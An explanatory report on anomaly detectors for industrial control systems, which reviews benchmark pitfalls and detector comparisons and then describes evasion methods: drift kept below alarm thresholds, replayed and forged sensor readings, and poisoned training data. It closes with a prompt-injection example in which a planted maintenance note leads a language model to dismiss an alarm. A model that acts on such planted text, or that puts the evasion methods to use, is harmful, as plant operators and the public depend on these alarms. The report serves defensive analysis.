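A detector that is wrong about only one normal minute in a thousand can still have a precision of just 5%, because normal minutes far outnumber attack minutes. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small office network, assuming a million log entries a day and two intrusions that each leave ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion entry would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

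Axelsson's figures were assumptions, but his argument holds as long as attacks are rare. At the water plant, catching all 30 attack minutes instead of 27 would raise precision from 4.9% to 5.4%, while cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would raise it to 34%. Precision also depends on how often attacks happen. With one such attack a month, as might happen during a campaign against water utilities, the detector's precision would be 38% without either improvement. Staff would therefore have reason to take alarms more seriously when other utilities are reporting intrusions.

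### Grouping alarms

People would count the attack's 27 consecutive flagged minutes as one alarm. If the software also merges consecutive minutes, the share of alarms that are real depends on how the 526 false minutes are spread out. If they are scattered, they remain 526 alarms, and the share falls from 5% to 0.2%. If they come in runs of ten, as they might on a hot afternoon of high demand, they become 53 alarms, and the share is about 2%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the vendor explains what counts as one alarm.

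Grouping cuts the work. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, 526 of them take 175 hours a year and 53 take about 18. But Axelsson believed that low precision would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there was time to investigate them all. He noted that the best time to bypass an ordinary burglar alarm is during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. He did not test his claim on security officers, but it seems plausible for a technician who has driven to a pumping station for 40 false alarms.

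A second check can help a great deal if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the software compares each flagged minute with a separate electricity meter on the pump, and this check confirms 90% of the real attack minutes and 1% of the false alarms. About 24 attack minutes and five false alarms would remain, raising precision from 5% to 82%. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both make mistakes on hot afternoons, the gain is much smaller.

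Some false alarms are useful. If a worn level sensor sets off an attack alarm, the alarm is false, but the maintenance team will want to know about the sensor. A plant that records the cause of every alarm can count these false alarms separately, and staff may be more patient with a detector that sometimes finds a broken sensor.

### Setting a false-alarm budget

A plant can fix a false-alarm budget in advance and set the detector's threshold to stay within it. Blakely shows how to turn such a budget into a daily workload. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. Koistinen and colleagues' network raised three or four an hour on SWaT's 2017 data, which would be 72 to 96 a day.

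The limit on false alarms has to cover all of the plant's detectors combined. If a utility ran ten detectors and allowed each one three false alarms a day, its staff could get 30 a day.

Many papers instead report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. This avoids choosing a threshold, but a useless detector can still have a high AUC. For example, a detector that scores 1% of normal readings above every attack reading, and the other 99% below every attack reading, has an AUC of 0.99. With a false-alarm budget of 0.1%, it detects nothing, because the threshold has to be higher than every attack reading's score. If it makes a decision every 30 seconds, staff would have to accept about 29 false alarms a day for it to detect any attack readings.

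### The standard recordings

Researchers need recordings of attacks to measure detection, and few real plants have any to share. Most detection papers on industrial control systems use recordings from the SWaT, WADI and HAI testbeds. The operators of each testbed recorded normal operation, attacked their own equipment, and labelled each reading as normal or attack.

These recordings contain few attacks. Fung and colleagues refer to 32 attacks in SWaT, while *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* gives results for 36. A detector that caught 30 of 36 would have a measured detection rate of 83%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. That range assumes that real attackers would choose the same sorts of attack as the testbed's operators.

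Attacks also take up far more of the recording than they would at a real plant. SWaT's ten-hour attack alone fills about 10% of the four days that include attacks. On a recording with that share of attack minutes, the same water plant detector would have a precision of 99%. A detector with high precision on SWaT could therefore have a precision of 5% in a working plant.

Shi and colleagues' tests exposed another defect in SWaT's normal data. Normal readings in the attack recording no longer match what detectors learned from the earlier days. Tuning a detector's threshold on the attack recording can hide this problem in a paper's results, but a utility cannot tune on attacks that have not happened yet.

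The three testbeds also suit different detectors. Kampourakis and colleagues measured how sharply readings jumped within each one-minute window, in standard deviations of normal behaviour. In HAI, the typical jump was larger during attacks (2.15) than in normal operation (1.73). In SWaT, it was much smaller during attacks (0.03 compared with 0.22), which fits their observation that SWaT's attacks often freeze readings. In WADI, it hardly differed between the two. A detector that looks for sudden jumps could therefore do reasonably well on HAI but rate SWaT's attacks as less anomalous than normal operation.

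A single "attack" label hides these differences. The same researchers trained a simple classifier that scored an F1 of 0.85 at separating SWaT's attacks from normal operation, but only 0.38 when it also had to name the kind of behaviour. They caution that the second task is harder for several reasons, so the drop does not prove that the usual scores conceal failures.

### A scoring rule that rewarded guessing

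For years, researchers scored these detectors with a rule called *point adjustment*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags at least one moment of an attack, the rule counts the whole attack as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the rationale that one alert during an attack may be enough for staff to react in time. In the paper's example, the rule raises the F1 score for the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

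Point adjustment overstates performance far too much when attacks are long, although the reasoning behind it is sensible. Suppose a detector flags 1% of minutes at random in a four-day recording with a single ten-hour attack. It will flag about six of the 600 attack minutes and 52 normal ones, so its F1 scored minute by minute is 0.02. The chance that it flags no attack minute is only 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so point adjustment will almost certainly count all 600 as detected. That raises its precision to 92% and its F1 to 0.96.

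Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real benchmarks in 2022. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that, in their tests, random scores got a higher adjusted F1 than the leading methods on most of the datasets, while their unadjusted F1 was the lowest. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, repeated the demonstration on artificial data, where random scores got an adjusted F1 of 0.891. Older papers that report only adjusted scores are therefore poor evidence that a detector works or that one detector is better than another.

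Researchers have since proposed stricter rules. Under one from Kim and colleagues, described in *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023), a detector gets credit for the whole attack only if it flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, the random detector would have to flag 120 of the 600 attack minutes, so it would get no extra credit for the six it flagged. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a rule that requires the first alarm to come within a set time of the attack's start. This rule seems better suited to a plant, because staff need an early alarm more than a continuous one. In the water tank, a first alarm in the tenth hour would be useless, however many later minutes the detector flagged.

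Lyu tested whether a random detector could still score well under the newer rules, using 250 recordings from one archive and several other benchmarks, none of them SWaT, WADI or HAI. A single random attempt generally did not score well under any of the newer rules, but the best of several attempts sometimes did. Under affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near an attack, the best of three random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Repeated attempts also produced high scores on measures based on AUC, but mostly not on those based on precision, because a random detector's precision cannot rise much above the share of readings that belong to attacks.

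Training a neural network involves random choices, so its score can vary from run to run, and researchers often train it several times. If a paper reports only the best run, that score is partly luck, so a buyer should ask how many runs there were and what the typical one scored.

### From a simulator to a sodium plant

*Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, October 2026) compares 11 detectors at Argonne. Blakely fixed the false-alarm budget before seeing any results. Four of the detectors were classical, including PCA, two were neural networks (an autoencoder and a recurrent network), two tracked dependencies between sensors, and three were causal methods. Blakely ran them all on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant in use since the 1990s, and on the real sodium test loop, whose record covers 134 days in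 2025.

Neither recording contained attacks, so Blakely altered normal data to imitate nine kinds of attack, based on weaknesses that a safety analysis had found in the sodium facility. The simulator lacked the equipment for two of them. Each kind had four levels of severity. At the first level, the altered readings stayed within the plant's normal operating range. At the second, they often went well beyond the usual values but remained within each sensor's allowed range. The third pushed readings towards the limits of that allowed range, and the fourth could aim beyond those limits.

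The main results use the second severity, because an ordinary limit alarm would not trigger at that level. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged at a budget of 0.1%.

| Imitated attack | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Plant, classical | Plant, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors move together | – | – | 1.00 | 0.12 |
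| Sensors go outside their observed values | – | – | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Flow readings oscillate | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Small changes that look like an operator's | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A control loop becomes unstable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Linked readings shift consistently | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Sensors become less precise | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A sensor drifts and drops out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
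| Old readings replace live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the simulator, the best classical detector flagged everything in six of the seven cases. On the plant, it still did so in five of those six, but its score on oscillating flows fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The neural detectors did much worse. They flagged every drifting reading on the simulator but only 10% on the plant. The detectors that track dependencies did well on five of the seven attacks on the simulator but only one of them on the plant.

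The classical column shows better results than any single detector would, because it reports the best of four detectors for each attack, chosen after the results were in. Plant operators don't know which attack is coming, so they can't choose the best detector in advance. They could run all four, but if each raised the three false alarms a day it is allowed, they might get up to 12.

The figures in the neural column may look worse than they should because they count flagged readings, while staff need only notice the attack. At 30-second intervals, an hour contains 120 readings. A detector that scores each of them and flags 12% would raise about 14 alarms in an hour of attack, compared with an average of about 0.1 in a normal hour, and staff might well notice the difference. A detector that flags 1% or less would raise about one alarm or none in an hour of attack, which staff could easily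 dismiss.

At this budget, no detector of any type caught replayed readings on either process. Replayed readings are recordings of normal operation, so they look normal except that they don't match what the plant is doing now. At the water plant, a technician with a measuring tape would find the mismatch immediately.

Ordinary limit alarms raised no false alarms, but for the typical imitated attack they flagged no readings at the first three severity levels and only 11% at the most severe.

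The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator to the plant better than their scores did. At the 0.1% budget, Blakely could rank ten detectors, and about ten of the 45 pairs changed order between the simulator and the plant. Agreement this strong, averaged over several budgets, would arise by chance about one time in 41. The agreement weakened when Blakely looked only at the second severity or combined the results differently, so Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one. Rankings differed more between two attacks on the same process than between the two processes. A utility choosing a detector may therefore learn more from tests of the attacks it fears than from tests on a similar plant.

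The study has several limits. Its two processes differ in other ways besides one being real, so the fall in performance may have come partly from the change from chemicals to sodium. Blakely altered the readings after recording them, so the controllers could not react to the changes. The detectors were trained and tested on data from the same period, which also supplied their thresholds, so the reported false-alarm rates may be too low. None of the imitated attacks adapted to the detector, as a capable intruder might.

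### Thirty methods on real faults

In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with equipment faults instead of attacks. They trained 30 methods, 26 based on deep learning and four simpler ones, on data from the same simulator and from a small distillation plant in Germany with 34 sensors and actuators. The plant ran three processes, and its faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and human mistakes. Some faults happened naturally, and the researchers caused others deliberately.

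The average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the real plant, where no method exceeded 0.718. The last column below, added for comparison, is the calculated F1 of an alarm that never stops. Such an alarm detects every fault, and its precision equals the share of faulty readings (25% to 41% here).

| Recording | Average of 30 methods | Best deep method | Best simple method | Alarm that never stops |
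|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | – |
| Butanol and water | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Ether purification | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Water | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that measures how well alarms and faults overlap in time, so the last column gives only a rough comparison. The comparison still suggests that an F1 around 0.5 can be close to worthless when faults fill a third of the recording.

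The paper gives three reasons for the fall. Real faults usually develop gradually, while the simulator's begin as sudden steps that last for the whole run. The plant's sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulator's. A working control system also partly hides the fault by correcting for it.

In the water tank, a pipe leaking 5 cubic metres an hour could be hidden in this way, because the PLC would still keep the water in its normal range of 2 to 3 metres. But the pump would take 34 minutes to fill the tank instead of 30, and the water would take 48 minutes to fall instead of 60. A detector that monitors only the level range would miss the leak, but one that also monitors the pump could find it. Hartung and colleagues therefore recommend including control actions in the data.

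The simulator may also be too easy. In one study, an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it, so a high score is weak evidence that a method has learned anything useful about a plant.

Rankings carried over less well in Hartung and colleagues' study than in Blakely's. Their supporting tables show that the method with the best average F1 on the real plant came 28th of 30 on the simulator. Even within the plant's three recordings, it ranked first on two and 28th on the other. Blakely suggests that the rankings varied so much because each recording had different faults, whereas the Argonne study applied the same imitated attacks to both processes. That explanation is plausible, but buyers can't choose which faults their plants will have, so the rankings may not hold for them.

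### One attack at a time

Averages can also hide which kinds of attack a detector catches best. *Poster*, a three-page conference paper by Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), compared four detectors on a recording from a water-distribution testbed and scored each kind of attack separately. Two of the detectors monitored network traffic and two monitored the physical process.

GeCo, which learns rules about the process, had the best overall score, 0.62 out of 1. A detector that times network messages scored 0.20. But the timing detector did better than GeCo on two attack techniques. It scored 0.87 to GeCo's 0.55 when attackers flooded the network to block communication, and 0.71 to 0.62 when they forged reports from devices. GeCo was best or tied for best on the other four techniques.

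Lenz and colleagues propose that plants share information about current attacks and switch to the detector that suits those attacks. This could help during a campaign in which attackers repeat a technique, but it could leave a plant exposed to the next one. Lenz and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest giving the chosen detector more weight in a vote instead of turning the others off. A small plant would find it simpler to run one detector of each kind all the time, with a shared limit on false alarms.

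The comparison covers six techniques but only three attack scenarios, because the researchers often attached several labels to one attack. The scores are therefore not independent. They also measure only detection, with no penalty for false alarms. The comparison is enough to show that a single overall figure can mislead a buyer, but not to establish which detector a plant should use against flooding.

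### Does deep learning earn its cost?

Hartung and colleagues argue that deep methods consistently beat simple ones on the real plant, with an average best F1 of 0.624 against 0.562, and have more room to improve. Their supporting tables weaken the first claim. PCA scored 0.463 on the water recording, higher than the 0.433 the paper gives for the best simple method, so the simple methods' average should be 0.572. That reduces deep learning's advantage to about 0.05, and deep learning had 26 chances to produce the best score, compared with four for simple methods.

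Scores are even closer when averaged across each family of methods. The simple methods averaged an F1 of 0.548, compared with 0.564 for the best deep family, which combines several techniques. The simple methods came first, by 0.384 to 0.364, on the area under the precision–recall curve, which takes every possible threshold into account.

Blakely's results favour the classical methods much more strongly, but they are not a fair test of how well neural networks can do, because Blakely set the networks' training options once and never tuned them. Hartung and colleagues tried different settings for each method, within a limit of 24 hours. With tuning, the networks at the sodium plant might have done considerably better than 12%.

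Computing power is a small part of the cost of using a neural detector. In Blakely's timing tests, neural detectors took about as long as classical ones to score new data, and only the causal methods were clearly slower. The larger costs are collecting clean data, hiring someone who can tune the network, and retraining and checking the detector at every new plant. A nuclear facility may also have to convince a regulator that the detector behaves as intended.

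For a plant that runs steadily, these two studies support starting with a simple method such as PCA and adding a neural network only if it catches more rehearsed attacks within the same limit on false alarms. Blakely expects deep learning to do better than simple methods at plants that often start up, shut down or switch products, because a fixed model of normal operation would no longer be enough. Neither study tested this. More than 96% of the labelled segments in the sodium plant's record were steady, with no startups or shutdowns, and Hartung and colleagues removed those phases from their data.

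### Performance in service

These studies don't show how a detector has performed over a year at a working plant, which is what a utility deciding whether to buy one would most like to know. Blakely used a real facility's data but added the attacks afterwards, and Hartung and colleagues used a pilot plant. A review they cite found that researchers had applied only 12% of the methods it covered to real industrial data, mainly because companies keep such data confidential.

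More data from real plants are becoming available. *NoBOOM*, a 2025 collection of chemical-process recordings, includes labelled data from a running process at BASF. Researchers can use such recordings to test a detector on a real plant's noise and routine changes, but not to learn whether staff would act on its alarms.

Surveys come closer to real operating conditions. In this year's SANS survey, dedicated OT detection platforms detected 38% of reported incidents, but that figure comes without the number of false alarms, so precision can't be calculated.

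A useful service record would list the hours of monitoring, every alarm and its cause, every incident found by other means, and every change to the alarm threshold. Vendors probably have much of this information already, and a utility could require them to release it as a condition of purchase.

The utility can also run its own trial by recording a detector's alarms for a few months without sending them to anyone's phone. Staff would check the alarms during working hours and rehearse a few attacks to see what the detector misses. The trial needs to be fairly long, because three months without a false alarm would still be consistent with a true rate of about one a month. It should also include a heatwave and a maintenance shutdown, when the readings are most likely to differ from what the detector learned.

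## Attacks designed to escape a detector

Most published detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A capable intruder would learn that the plant has a detector and plan around it. They could keep every false reading close enough to the detector's prediction to stay below the alarm threshold. They could also hide a large disturbance by replaying old readings or forging plausible new ones, or corrupt the detector's training data so that it classifies the attack as normal.

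### Staying below the threshold

The cumulative-sum detector at the small water plant subtracts an allowance of 0.8 centimetres from each minute's residual and raises an alarm when the running total exceeds 5. If an attacker makes every reported level exactly 0.8 centimetres lower than predicted, the total stays at zero. Each prediction starts from the last reported level, so the false readings also lower the next predictions. After 100 minutes, the reported level is 80 centimetres below the real one without having triggered an alarm.

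An attacker who wants to act quickly could begin with a jump of 5.8 centimetres, which takes the total to exactly 5. The largest undetected gap after *n* minutes is therefore *τ* + *nδ*, or 5 + 0.8*n* centimetres.

Suppose the attacker skips the jump and starts the attack when the pump starts, with the water at 2 metres. The PLC stops the pump when the reported level reaches 3 metres, but the actual level is 3.32 metres. During the second filling, the water reaches the float switch at 3.7 metres, 1 hour and 52 minutes after the attack began. Without the float switch, the tank would overflow during the third filling, after about three hours.

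Reducing the allowance would slow the attacker down but cause more false alarms, because ordinary residuals average 0.5 centimetres.

A better defence is to predict the level from the flows alone, because the attacker's false readings then have no effect on the prediction. The gap between the predicted and reported levels grows every minute, and the alarm sounds in the fifth minute, when the reported level is only 4 centimetres wrong. But the plant has to buy and maintain an outlet flow meter, and a meter that read 1 cubic metre an hour too low would cause a false alarm after about 20 minutes.

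Klymenko's method predicts the level mostly from the flows. With the same 0.8-centimetre allowance, an attacker could shift the reported level by only 0.24 centimetres a minute undetected. This limit holds only if the attacker can't falsify the flow meters too.

### How much damage can an undetected attacker do?

If an attacker always stays below the alarm threshold, every detector has a detection rate of zero, so that rate can't be used to compare detectors. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a different measure. For each threshold, they calculate the largest deviation an attacker can cause per unit of time without setting off an alarm, and plot it against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

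The calculation assumes that the attacker has taken over a sensor or an actuator and knows the plant's model, the statistical test and the threshold. Few real attackers would know all that, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

At the small water plant, the attacker needs a gap of at least 70 centimetres for the water to reach the float before the PLC stops the pump. The table shows how long that gap takes to build at the fastest steady drift each detector would miss.

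| Detector | Fastest undetected drift | Time to a 70 cm gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when any single residual exceeds 4 cm | 4 cm a minute | 18 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, predicting from the last report | 0.8 cm a minute | 88 minutes |
| Cumulative sum, predicting mostly from the flows | 0.24 cm a minute | Nearly 5 hours |

To complete the comparison, the plant would have to run each detector on a normal recording and count the false alarms.

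Urbina and colleagues made this comparison on a tank in a room-sized water treatment testbed. The PLC closed the inlet at 0.8 metres and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so an attacker had to make the water rise another 30 centimetres to cause a spill. When the cumulative sum test was set to give one false alarm every 170 minutes, no undetected attack could spill water. With a test on single residuals, undetected attacks could cause large spills unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent.

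One false alarm every 170 minutes is about eight a day. Urbina and colleagues consider that tolerable, but a utility with one technician might not. The estimate is also rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would have included only about three false alarms.

Better models of the process reduced the damage further. In another part of the testbed, the attacker falsified an acidity reading so that the plant kept adding acid. With the best model, the attacker needed more than five minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the filters, compared with less than three for the two simpler models. None of the models could prevent that damage indefinitely.

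Predicting a signal from a closely related one as well as from its own past also left the attacker less room to alter the signal undetected, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. The researchers tested this on traffic from a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers, where an automated search found 4,310 statistically significant pairs of related signals. Someone who knows the plant would still have to decide which pairs reflect real physical links.

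Attacks on actuators were harder to hide in a simulated power grid because the attacker couldn't fully control how the grid would respond. A controller that adds up past errors and corrects for them brought the grid's frequency back to 60 hertz, while a simpler one left it permanently wrong. But several controllers that add up past errors can make a grid unstable when they work in parallel, and they don't help against false sensor readings.

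An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residuals at zero while doing anything the equipment allows. In that case, only limits on the equipment itself, such as the water plant's float switch, cap the damage. The switch needs testing, and a stuck float occasionally causes an unnecessary stop.

### Replayed and forged readings

Blakely found that no detector caught replayed readings when false alarms were limited to 0.1%. Those tests did not measure how much of the plant an attacker would have to control to hide a real attack. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied that question in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. They used an autoencoder on two water distribution systems, a simulation with 43 measurements and the WADI testbed, from which they used 82. Their attacker could intercept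 readings on the way from the PLCs to the detector and change some or all of them.

Replaying old readings for every measurement almost completely hid the attacks. On the simulated system, replaying old readings for only some measurements made the detector flag more attack readings than it did with no concealment, unless the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 measurements. This happened because the old readings did not match the live ones.

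An attacker can avoid this problem by forging readings that agree with the live ones. The researchers tested one attacker who knew the detector's design and thresholds, and another who knew only that the plant used a detector of this general type. The second attacker learned what normal readings looked like by recording the plant's traffic. The table gives the share of attack readings that the detector still flagged.

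| Attacker's method and access | Simulated system | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replays all readings | 0% | 7% |
| Forges any reading, knows the detector | 14% | 7% |
| Forges any reading, doesn't know the detector | 14% | 31% |
| Forges one PLC's readings, knows the detector | 34% | 12% |
| Forges one PLC's readings, doesn't know the detector | 34% | 36% |
| Sees and forges only one PLC's readings, doesn't know the detector | 39% | 45% |

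On WADI, the informed attacker cut the detection rate to 12% by changing only 4 of the 82 readings. The uninformed attacker needed only 16 hours of normal readings to forge convincing ones, and each took about 5 milliseconds to compute. In a live trial on the testbed, the detector caught four of five manipulations when the attacker didn't conceal them and none when the attacker did, though the attacker in that trial could change every reading.

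These results suggest that keeping a detector's settings secret is worthwhile but gives limited protection. On WADI, secrecy raised the detection rate from 7% to 31% when the attacker could forge everything, but it made no difference on the simulated system. The uninformed attacker's forgeries also fooled two other neural detectors with different designs. This is another reason to combine detectors that measure different things.

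A plant could also vary its threshold at random, so that a cautious attacker has to stay below the lowest value. But the plant would get more false alarms whenever it used that value.

Much cruder forgeries can also escape detection. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four published detectors, none based on deep learning, against an attacker who knew neither the plant's physics nor the alarm thresholds. The attacker replaced readings with each sensor's average, with random values that had the same average and spread, or with old recordings. Three of the four detectors were vulnerable, and sending constant averages could reduce the detection rate to zero.

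In Blakely's tests, PCA easily caught sensors frozen far from their usual levels, but Erba and Tippenhauer froze theirs at the average. At the water plant, a level that stayed at 2.5 metres all afternoon would be within the normal range, but anyone who knew its usual sawtooth pattern would see that something was wrong.

Erba and Tippenhauer recommend checking whether related sensors agree, whether each reading follows plausibly from the last, and whether the readings have their usual statistical pattern. An attacker who replays a full set of old readings can pass all these checks except when the replay starts and stops, because the old readings may not line up with the live ones. Detecting the replay between those points requires a measurement the attacker can't change. They compare the attack to replaying old security-camera footage of a public place, which anyone could expose by comparing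 the weather in the footage with the actual weather there.

The water plant could add a second level sensor or a separate electricity meter on the pump. The sensor may be cheap, but it needs its own wire and regular calibration, and it will have its own faults. If its readings pass through the same PLC as the first sensor's, an attacker who controls that PLC can forge both.

Sensors that cryptographically sign their readings would also make forgery harder, but Erba and colleagues point out that signing adds overhead to normal operation. Signatures don't help if the attacker takes over the computer that runs the detector.

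A cheaper method is to recognise each sensor by its characteristic electrical and measurement noise. In a study listed by CPS-VO, an online research library, this method identified many sensors at two water testbeds with more than 90% accuracy and caught attacks designed to cause no alarms in statistical detectors. An error rate of several percent would still produce too many false alarms unless the plant waited for several failed checks in a row. The method could also miss an attack that replays a sensor's own recorded readings, because they contain its genuine noise. Engineers would need to record the noise again whenever they replaced a sensor.

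### Corrupting the training data

An intruder might alter the historian's records before a detector is trained on them, or engineers might include an unnoticed attack in the training data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how such corrupted data affected 11 detectors on SWaT. They added attack readings, labelled as normal, to the training data in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean data. In separate tests, they added random noise to some of the normal readings.

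The table shows nine of the detectors. The last column is the F1 score in whichever test hurt the detector most.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean data | F1, worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a short sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded its neighbourhood is | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training readings | 0.87 | 0.20 |
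| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training readings | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Which side of a learned boundary it is on | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Distance from the usual linear pattern | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram method | How rare each value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it | 0.73 | 0.73 |

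Four of the five detectors with the best clean scores lost half their F1 or more when only 1% of attack readings went into the training data. The nearest-neighbour method fell from 0.85 to 0.34. It compares each reading with the most similar ones in its training data, so a few attack readings can make a later attack look familiar. PCA summarises the whole recording, so a few bad readings have little influence on it. Random noise had little effect on any detector, though Ozbek and colleagues tried only one noise level.

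For most of the detectors, the researchers shuffled the SWaT readings before splitting them into training and test data, so readings from the same attack, perhaps seconds apart, could appear in both. The results apply best to an intruder who rehearses an attack while the detector is learning and later repeats it. An unrelated intrusion during training might do much less harm.

PCA's good result also has limits, because the researchers chose attack readings at random or by their closeness to normal and did not design them to mislead a particular detector. They cite earlier work in which deliberate corruption distorted PCA. They also set every detector's alarm threshold using clean data, which a plant with a compromised historian might not have.

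If the water plant records for a month, 1% of the recording is about seven hours. Besides checking the sensors by hand, staff could compare the historian's readings with those of a separate meter during that month. They should keep a copy of the recording that nobody on the plant network can alter. Before replacing an old detector with a retrained one, they could run both on a few rehearsed attacks. These precautions take staff time and delay updates, so the plant may have more false alarms when summer demand arrives.

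### StealthCup

In 2025, the Austrian Institute of Technology ran a contest in which teams attacked a simulated company and plant while trying to avoid alarms. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 people took part in 12 teams, nine of them from professional security companies. Each team had its own copy of the network, including a virtual PLC that controlled a water pump. The office task was to create an administrator account, and the plant task was to cause a simulated chemical spill. Teams lost points for every alert they triggered.

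The organisers monitored the network with two open-source tools, Wazuh and Suricata, and two unnamed commercial products, in seven configurations altogether. Eleven of the 32 attack techniques (34%) set off no alert in any configuration. The commercial products raised fewer alerts than the open-source tools but missed more attacks.

Before the contest, the organisers wrote their own rules for Wazuh and Suricata and confirmed that these rules caught every planned route of attack. The teams then found other ways to carry out the same actions. One command, for instance, triggered an alert when a team ran it with one tool but not with another. Some teams set off an alarm by opening decoy files in an early attempt and seem to have avoided those files in later attempts.

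Kern and colleagues also used three teams' attempts to measure the share of each tool's alerts that were false. The share was 68% to 95% for Wazuh, partly because Wazuh records ordinary logins as minor alerts. It was 22% to 33% for the commercial network monitor, at most 14% for Suricata, and zero for the commercial product that monitored individual computers. The paper's abstract reports rates above 90% for both open-source tools, Wazuh and Suricata, but the paper's detailed figures support this only for Wazuh.

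Eight teams completed the office task, but only one reached the plant objective without help. That team had focused on finishing rather than avoiding detection, and it ranked last for stealth in the office task. Reaching the plant unnoticed may therefore be much harder than the 34% figure suggests.

The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Teams saw alerts almost immediately and could start again with a clean score, which a real intruder usually can't do. No defenders responded to the alerts. But the teams had only a day, while a real intruder may have months.

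The contest didn't test learned baselines. Two anomaly-detection vendors declined to take part because the network was too small for their products to learn from. Also, no detector checked whether the water level was physically plausible. The successful team set a tank-level limit to zero in the PLC's program, and such a detector might have detected the result even if the network tools had not.

Using both a network detector and a process detector can help the plant catch an attack that evades one of them, but this depends on how the plant combines their results. If either detector can raise an alarm on its own, the attacker has to fool both, but staff get the false alarms from both. If the plant waits for both to agree, staff get fewer false alarms, but the attacker only has to fool one.

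### Does AI give the attacker the advantage?

None of these studies tested whether a frontier model could evade a detector by itself. Evasion already took little computing in 2019, when Erba and colleagues prepared their forgeries on a laptop in less than ten minutes. The hard part was knowing how to do it, and current models could probably supply much of that knowledge.

AI could also speed up the trial and error that helped the StealthCup teams. An attacker can install a free tool such as Suricata on their own computer and have a model try variations of an attack until one causes no alert. This is a serious problem for signatures and default rules, because everyone has the same copy. Rules that a plant writes for itself are harder to test attacks against unless the attacker steals them.

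Defenders can run the same trials, and they already have the plant's real settings and recordings. A tool like PNNL's ALOHA could help them find gaps in their rules, though a small utility may have nobody to fix the gaps.

Writing attacks faster helps an attacker much less against the physical defences. A model might write the forgery in minutes, but the attacker still needs nearly five hours to open a 70-centimetre gap at 0.24 centimetres a minute. Anyone who measures the tank by hand during that time could discover the attack. However good their model is, the attacker can't forge a reading from a meter they can't reach. For the small water plant, a separate meter and the float switches are therefore a better first purchase than a more sophisticated detector that gets all its readings from the same PLC.

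## Connecting AI to a plant and letting it act

A plant that installs an AI detector, or a language model to explain alarms, has one more computer system to protect. If that system can also send commands, its mistakes can affect physical equipment such as pumps.

### What a defensive system adds to the risks

An AI service in a supplier's data centre needs a connection to the plant's data, and an attacker who breaks into the supplier may be able to use that connection to reach the plant. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A utility that had just disconnected its old PLC from the internet could therefore expose the pump again by replacing that PLC with one of these devices.

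The supplier may also hold sensitive data. The agencies are most concerned about engineering records, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic, because these stay useful for years. These records would save an attacker much of the work of learning how to manipulate the process. Old process readings, such as last week's tank levels, matter less, but a model trained on them may retain information about how the plant behaves.

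A language model also reads text that an attacker may have written. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in that text for the model to follow. An intruder might add a note to a maintenance record stating that engineers have approved tonight's change to the pump. A detector that only compares numbers would not be affected by the note, but a language model might dismiss the alarm because of it.

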